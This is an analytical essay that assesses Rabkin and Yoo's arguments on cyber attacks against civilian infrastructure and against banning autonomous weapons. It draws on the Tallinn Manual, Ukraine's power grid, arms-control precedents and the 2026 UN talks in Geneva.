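The first edition of the Tallinn Manual appeared in 2013 and the second in 2017. Rabkin and Yoo accuse its experts of announcing law for a kind of war that no state had acknowledged fighting. They write that the experts, by relying on Additional Protocol I, "assume away the most important questions in a field that has just opened". Rabkin (2013) had criticized the manual more harshly at a briefing in Washington. He said that it reflected the Red Cross view of war, which he described as the way Switzerland would have fought the Second World War if it had taken part.

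The manual is more permissive than this suggests. Its experts count a cyber operation as an "attack" only if it can be expected to injure people or damage objects. Most of them would treat a loss of function as damage only when the repair requires new physical parts. On that view, an operation that froze a civilian payment network for two days and then let it restart would not break the ban on attacking civilian objects. The experts also disagreed about how to classify an operation that crashed a major stock exchange, because some doubted that financial loss alone counts as damage. The ICRC, by contrast, regards disabling a civilian system as an attack.

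Governments have since supplied some of the evidence that was missing in 2017. France's defence ministry stated in 2019 that a cyber operation is an attack if the target stops providing its service, even temporarily. Roy Schöndorf, then Israel's deputy attorney general, argued in 2020 that loss of function is not enough and that the attacker must expect physical damage. Much of what Rabkin wants to do to banks and websites may already be lawful if Israel is right, but he needs the law to change if France is. In October 2024, states at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent adopted by consensus a resolution calling for the protection of civilians and civilian objects from cyber operations in armed conflict. The statements and the resolution show that governments are arguing about what counts as an attack and that hardly any claims a right to attack civilian property,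 though Rabkin could fairly object that these are still words.

The charge that the manual's experts went beyond state practice has more support in a separate dispute, over peacetime operations. The second edition treats sovereignty as a rule that a state can break merely by interfering with computers in another's territory. Jack Goldsmith and Alex Loomis argue in the Hoover Institution's *"Defend Forward" and Sovereignty* that the detailed rules the manual derives from this are not customary law. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule of this kind, while France accepts that it is.

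### Borrowing the law of the sea raider

Before he wrote the book, Rabkin and the computer scientist Ariel Rabkin worked out an alternative to the manual's approach in *To Confront Cyber Threats, We Must Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict* (2012). They argue that cyber conflict resembles old naval war more than an invasion. In land war, armies and local people had a bargain: civilians who stayed out of the fighting kept their lives and property. Navies had no such bargain and seized merchant ships to hurt the enemy's trade, protecting the crews but not the cargo. A hacker likewise never meets the enemy's civilians and can cost them money without endangering their lives.

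Rabkin and Rabkin propose retaliating in steps. A government might begin by breaking into an opponent's network and leaving a mocking message, then block websites, and then disrupt finance or transport for hours or days. They also argue that military networks can be more dangerous targets than civilian ones. An officer who suddenly loses contact with his superiors may panic, and commanders who fear losing control of their nuclear weapons may use them first. This is one of the better arguments for the proposal because it gives a reason to spare some military targets even when the attacker could hit them precisely.

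Rabkin would also revive the privateer, a private captain whom a government licensed to raid enemy ships. The United States Constitution still lets Congress grant these licences, called letters of marque, and Rabkin thinks private security experts could receive something similar for hacking back. *Navigating Conflicts in Cyberspace*, a 2013 article by Rabkin and Rabkin in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, suggests legal limits modelled on prize courts, which decided whether a captor had taken a ship lawfully and could keep it. A prize court had power over a captor because he needed its judgment to sell the ship. It would not have that power over a hacker who wiped a company's records, because he would have nothing to sell, and the court would have nothing to give back to the company.

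The law of naval war still differs from the law on land. Kraska (2025), in *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea*, explains that a commander who attacks a warship must weigh the harm to civilians near it, but not to civilians on board. But Additional Protocol I's targeting rules already apply to naval attacks that may harm civilians on land, where most cyber attacks would have their effects. The comparison with naval war also fails because a raider could stop a merchant ship, read its papers and take everyone off before sinking it, while an attacker who cuts off a city's electricity cannot first remove the patients who depend on ventilators.

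### Deaths in a blackout

Rabkin and Yoo describe the loss of a city's electricity as an "inconvenience". Vitkowsky replies that an attack that cut off the power would almost inevitably kill people. Traffic lights would fail and cause accidents, ambulances would arrive late, and food and medicine would spoil. While he was writing, hospitals in Texas were evacuating infants from intensive care ahead of Hurricane Harvey because they feared a power cut would stop the infants' respirators.

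The blackout of August 2003 supports him. New York City lost power for little more than a day, in peacetime, with its emergency services intact. The public health researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that the blackout caused about 90 additional deaths. A strike on an airfield or a barracks may well kill fewer people. Rabkin and Yoo's own test would then forbid the attack on the grid, unless the planners counted only people the weapon killed directly. The proposal is easier to defend for a short interruption of card payments or government websites, although Vitkowsky warns that the effects of a financial crash are also impossible to foresee.

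### The comparison with German submarine warfare

Perez thinks Rabkin and Yoo reason like German lawyers in the First World War, whose arguments about submarines Isabel Hull describes in *A Scrap of Paper*, her history of international law during the war. The rules for attacking merchant ships were based on surface cruisers, which could stop a ship and see to the crew's safety. Submarines could seldom do this without exposing themselves. The German lawyers argued that the old rules did not cover the new weapon, and that a quick war was the most humane in any case. British lawyers answered that the duty to save passengers and crew applied to every vessel.

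His comparison is about legal method, and he makes it when discussing the law on resorting to force, not the law on choosing targets. The aims also differed, since the German lawyers were defending attacks that drowned civilians, while Rabkin and Yoo want to spare civilians. In Rabkin's own account of Germany, which is almost the reverse, jurists insisted that war concerned only states, and so came to see civilian resistance as monstrous and excused great brutality in suppressing it. Britain and America, he argues, attacked the enemy's property but kept some regard for his life.

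Both accounts can be right, because Rabkin and Yoo take the British view of what a navy may seize and something like the German view of what should happen when an old rule restricts the use of a new weapon. The promise of a quick war deserves particular suspicion. Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917, expecting to defeat Britain within months, and by April it was also at war with the United States.

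### Ukraine's power grid

In December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for up to six hours, and a year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The effects were reversible, and no deaths were reported. But these limited attacks did not replace heavier force. In October 2022 Russia began a campaign of missile and drone strikes on power stations and substations across Ukraine, and hackers caused another outage during the first wave of strikes.

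Russia said that it was hitting energy, military command and communications facilities, much as NATO had in 1999. Its officials also came close to describing the strikes as a way to put pressure on Ukraine's government. In November 2022 Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said that Ukraine's leaders could end their people's suffering by meeting Russia's demands, much as NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, had said of Milošević.

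In March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants over these strikes for Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded its Black Sea Fleet. In June it issued warrants for Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the men were responsible for directing attacks at civilian objects. They added that, where a plant might have been a military objective, the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive. None of the four has stood trial.

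Rabkin and Yoo could say that their proposal would not excuse Russia's strikes, because the missiles killed people and the blackouts came in winter. But the proposal would make the case harder to prosecute. The charge of attacking civilian objects depends on Russia having chosen civilian property as a target, and Rabkin and Yoo would often permit that choice. Russia's lawyers could argue that wrecking transformers killed far fewer people than storming cities such as Bakhmut, where tens of thousands of soldiers were killed or wounded. On the charge of excessive harm, they could weigh the suffering against the prospect of an earlier end to the war, even though Ukraine did not give in that winter or in the next two.

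Ukraine's own campaign gives more support to Rabkin's position. Ukrainian drones have struck Russian oil refineries and export terminals, usually with few deaths, and Ukraine's allies have raised little legal objection. A refinery that fuels the army clearly passes the protocol's test, but an export terminal that mainly earns money passes only on a broad reading like the US Navy's. State practice may therefore be moving towards attacks on economic targets, as Rabkin and Yoo hoped. But Ukraine defends the strikes on the grounds that oil provides fuel and money for Russia's war, so it too argues within the existing rule.

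## The case against banning autonomous weapons

Rabkin and Yoo want fewer limits on what a state may attack, and they oppose new limits on the weapons it may use. In August 2017, Elon Musk and other technology leaders warned the United Nations in an open letter that autonomous weapons would let armies fight "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend" and could fall into the hands of terrorists and despots. More than 100 heads of robotics and AI companies signed the letter, according to CNAS's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017).

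Rabkin answered the signatories that September in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, *‘Killer Robots’ Can Make War Less Awful*. He argued that the weapons would make war less destructive and less likely, and that a ban on developing them would fail. The op-ed repeats much of his book with Yoo, including the idea of robots as tripwires. The signatories had asked governments to prevent an arms race and protect civilians, without saying how or explicitly calling for a ban. But Musk had also signed a 2015 letter that did call for one.

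### Weapons that already choose their targets

Rabkin points out that the United States already has autonomous weapons. He uses the Pentagon's definition and dates it to 2014, but it comes from a directive issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean a person must approve each shot.

Some of Rabkin's examples, such as reconnaissance robots, do not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon because they do not attack anything. His antimissile guns do. Quillette's *In defence of combat robots* (2018) notes that the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems also meet it in automatic mode. The countries that own these systems are unlikely to sign a treaty that outlaws them.

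That is a good objection to a sweeping ban, but many supporters of a treaty want narrower rules. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed forbidding autonomous weapons that target people or behave too unpredictably, and restricting the rest by type of target, area and duration. These rules would probably allow a ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open water, with a crew who can switch it off, but would forbid a drone that searches a town for armed men.

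Rabkin and Yoo also mention land mines, which explode when someone comes near, without a human identifying the target. This example weakens their argument, since most states have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because they cannot tell a soldier from a farmer.

### Tired soldiers and unreliable machines

Rabkin argues that taking people out of the firing decision could make war more humane, because tired or emotional soldiers make mistakes or use too much force. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has developed this argument in most detail. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all civilians with dignity and respect. A robot does not need to shoot first to save its own life, so it could wait until it was sure. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that would block any shot its programmed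 rules did not permit. He also suggests in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (2020) that robots working beside soldiers could monitor how everyone on the battlefield behaves.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, disputes the claim that only humans can comply with the law of armed conflict. He argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who reasons calmly, while real soldiers suffer from fear, anger and biased judgement. The case of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988 and killed 290 people, supports his view. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although their Aegis system had correctly recorded it as climbing.

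Human Rights Watch answered such arguments in *Losing Humanity* (2012) with the example of a frightened mother who runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise that she is afraid and the children are playing, while a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it. Better sensors might solve that problem. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive, describes a harder case in *Army of None* (2018). In Afghanistan, a girl of five or six walked around his sniper team's position with some goats, and the team realised she was scouting for the Taliban. Scharre thinks the law would have allowed them to shoot her and that a robot built to follow the law perfectly would have done so, but his team never considered it. A programmer could add a rule against shooting children, but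 would have to think of every such case in advance.

Rabkin and Yoo's evidence that machines make fewer errors than people comes from self-driving cars. They write that Google's system had driven more than half a million miles without an accident, while Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year and 32,000 die in crashes. At that rate, one death for every 94 million miles, human drivers would have had about a one-in-190 chance of a fatal crash over half a million miles, so Google's record was very weak evidence about deaths. The evidence has improved since. By 2025 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had far fewer serious-injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

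But other drivers are not trying to fool the car. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a test in which eight American marines tried to approach a robot trained to detect people. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight. An enemy could also trick a machine into attacking civilians.

Scharre also worries that copies of the same software share the same faults. Soldiers at 1,000 checkpoints make scattered mistakes, but if a program mistakes a common type of roof rack for a machine gun, every checkpoint may fire on cars that carry one until somebody finds the fault. The machines could have a lower average error rate than the soldiers and still cause a much worse disaster. Scharre therefore values human involvement in the decision partly because a person can notice that something is wrong and stop.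 However, a drone that needs a person's approval cannot attack when the enemy jams its radio link, and jamming in Ukraine has given both sides a strong reason to let drones finish an attack by themselves.

### Who answers for a mistake

Critics fear that leaders will blame the machine. Rabkin replies that people still give autonomous weapons their targets, missions and operating procedures, and so remain responsible. The ICRC partly agrees. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds says that the commander remains accountable and that "you cannot hold a machine accountable". She also thinks that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is wrong in itself, however well the technology works. Rabkin's argument about reducing errors does not address that objection.

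Human Rights Watch doubts that courts would often hold anyone responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistakes. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy armoured vehicles in a certain valley, and it attacks a school bus. He did not intend this and had no reason to expect it, so he has probably committed no war crime, and neither has the programmer who wrote the code years earlier. A pilot whose bomb goes astray because of a broken fin is not a criminal either, but autonomous weapons could make such cases far more common.

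Rabkin relies on lawsuits and public pressure to make weapons safer after accidents. Makers of cars and aircraft pay when their products malfunction, which gives them a reason to improve those products. He admits that an automatic missile defence might shoot down an airliner, but expects outrage, investigation and reform to follow. The aftermath of the *Vincennes* disaster is less reassuring. Some of the victims' families sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system, but a federal appeals court rejected the case in 1992 because American law bars such claims over wartime combat. The Navy punished nobody. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, without admitting liability.

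Requiring a human to take part in the decision to fire is a weak safeguard if he has only seconds to question the computer's output. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and killed its two crew. Ten days later another Patriot killed an American pilot. After these deaths, a Pentagon advisory board found that the system worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust its software.

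Rabkin concludes that if governments misuse force, "we should blame our elected leaders, not the weapons". Anthropic challenged the idea that only governments should decide how such technology is used when it asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), although a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation.

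### What earlier bans achieved

Rabkin writes that arms control has seldom kept anyone from inventing new weapons, citing the crossbow and the nuclear bomb. A church council condemned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, but European armies kept using them. Arms control has had more mixed results since 1900.

Supporters of a ban cite chemical weapons more often than any other precedent. An 1899 declaration against poison gas did not prevent its use in the First World War, when it killed about 90,000 people. After a 1925 treaty banned its use again, the main European armies of the Second World War kept large stocks but did not use them against each other in battle, partly because they feared retaliation. A 1993 convention then banned possession, and by July 2023 international inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Syria joined in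 2013 but still used sarin in 2017. In the sentence at issue, Rabkin denies only that treaties can stop people from inventing weapons. The chemical weapons treaties did not do that, but they helped to make the use of these weapons rare.

In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The ban is narrow, so armies can still use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs. It was also easy to accept, because a blinding laser does little that a rifle cannot. Autonomous weapons are expected to be fast, numerous and resistant to jamming, so states will find them harder to give up.

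The 1997 landmine treaty is better evidence for Rabkin's argument. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty restrained Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland for years, until they thought they might need mines. In 2025 they gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia, and all five were out by the end of February 2026.

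Rabkin adds that states have had more success agreeing on rules of warfare, especially rules that protect civilians, than restricting particular weapons. This could support some of the proposals he opposes. For example, a rule that a person must approve any attack on human beings would govern how armies use a weapon while leaving them free to develop it.

The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman also reject a ban, but they give more attention to regulation. The subtitle of their op-ed, which they introduced in *Killer Robots and the Laws of War in Monday's Wall Street Journal* (Anderson and Waxman, 2013), includes the words "make sure they're used ethically and legally". They want states to test these weapons against the existing law of armed conflict and gradually develop common standards. They warn that a ban risks stopping the development of automation that would make force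 "more precise and less harmful for civilians" (quoted in Hot Air, 2017). Their position depends on armies testing their weapons honestly, even though the tests are usually secret.

### Checking software, and keeping the lead

Rabkin's most persuasive argument is that a ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. These weapons rely on dual-use technology. The software that steers a car can also steer a tank, and a drone can carry a bomb as easily as a parcel. Many chemicals also have peaceful uses, such as chlorine, which purifies water. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention therefore bans any toxic chemical as a weapon while allowing its peaceful uses, and provides for factory inspections. Inspectors can measure a tank of chemicals, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be physically identical, and the owner could change the software after the inspectors had gone.

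States do cheat when nobody can check. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspection system. A rule about use would be somewhat easier to enforce, since investigators could examine wreckage and demand records showing who approved a strike, though a government could still forge or withhold those records. The rule of distinction has the same weakness, and few people think states should abolish it.

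Rabkin also fears that a ban would cancel an American advantage over "authoritarian rivals and terrorist enemies". But his argument about verification suggests that the advantage may not last long, if any country that can build a self-driving car can build an autonomous tank. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on AI, told NPR that criminal groups and even individuals can already buy or make some autonomous weapons. Rabkin could answer that criminals would ignore a treaty, but it might still reduce the number of factories making such weapons, and so the number that criminals could buy or steal.

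### Sovereignty and enforcement

Rabkin's doubts about weapons treaties resemble his earlier arguments about sovereignty. In *The Case for Sovereignty* (2004) and *Law Without Nations?* (2005), he argues that law needs a state that can enforce it and answers to its own citizens. International bodies have no army to compel obedience and no voters who can remove them. He thinks that when they claim authority over a constitutional democracy, they weaken a working system of law without putting anything comparable in its place.

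Rabkin's op-ed rests its case on verification and national advantage and never mentions sovereignty, so applying his theory of sovereignty to autonomous weapons is an inference. The theory does suggest why he would expect a ban to restrain law-abiding democracies more than dictatorships, since an American president has to deal with courts, Congress and the press. But it does not rule out weapons treaties, because elected senators consent to them and Congress can later pass a law that overrides them in domestic law.

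Yoo did apply this kind of reasoning to the Chemical Weapons Convention in a 1998 article. He argued that letting international inspectors exercise power over Americans raised constitutional problems, because nobody had appointed them as the Constitution requires. Together, the two men's objections leave little room for an acceptable ban on autonomous weapons, because inspections strong enough to verify it would give foreign officials power inside the United States.

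### The talks in Geneva

Governments negotiate about autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members and separate protocols on particular weapons, including blinding lasers. Any member can block an agreement because decisions require consensus. In 2023 the members asked a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries said in September 2025 that the resulting text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and that more than 70 did a year later. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons.

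The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. That autumn, only five states, including the United States, Russia and Israel, voted against a separate resolution on military AI. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but this time it objected that the resolution might lead to a system of global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Rabkin makes a similar complaint about international bodies. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few real weapons would count.

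The convention's review conference met from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations, and the ICRC wanted binding rules within a year. Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

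Delegates agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026) that Russia had insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", according to ABC News (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). However, the agreement leaves open whether any rules will be binding.

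The outcome fits Rabkin's expectation that powerful states will keep useful weapons, but it is poor evidence that a treaty could not work, because the states with the most to lose blocked the negotiations. Rauf says supporters of binding rules are increasingly willing to leave the convention and write their own treaty, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and Israel stayed out of both treaties. If they did so again, both the United States and Russia would keep the freedom that Rabkin wants for the United States.
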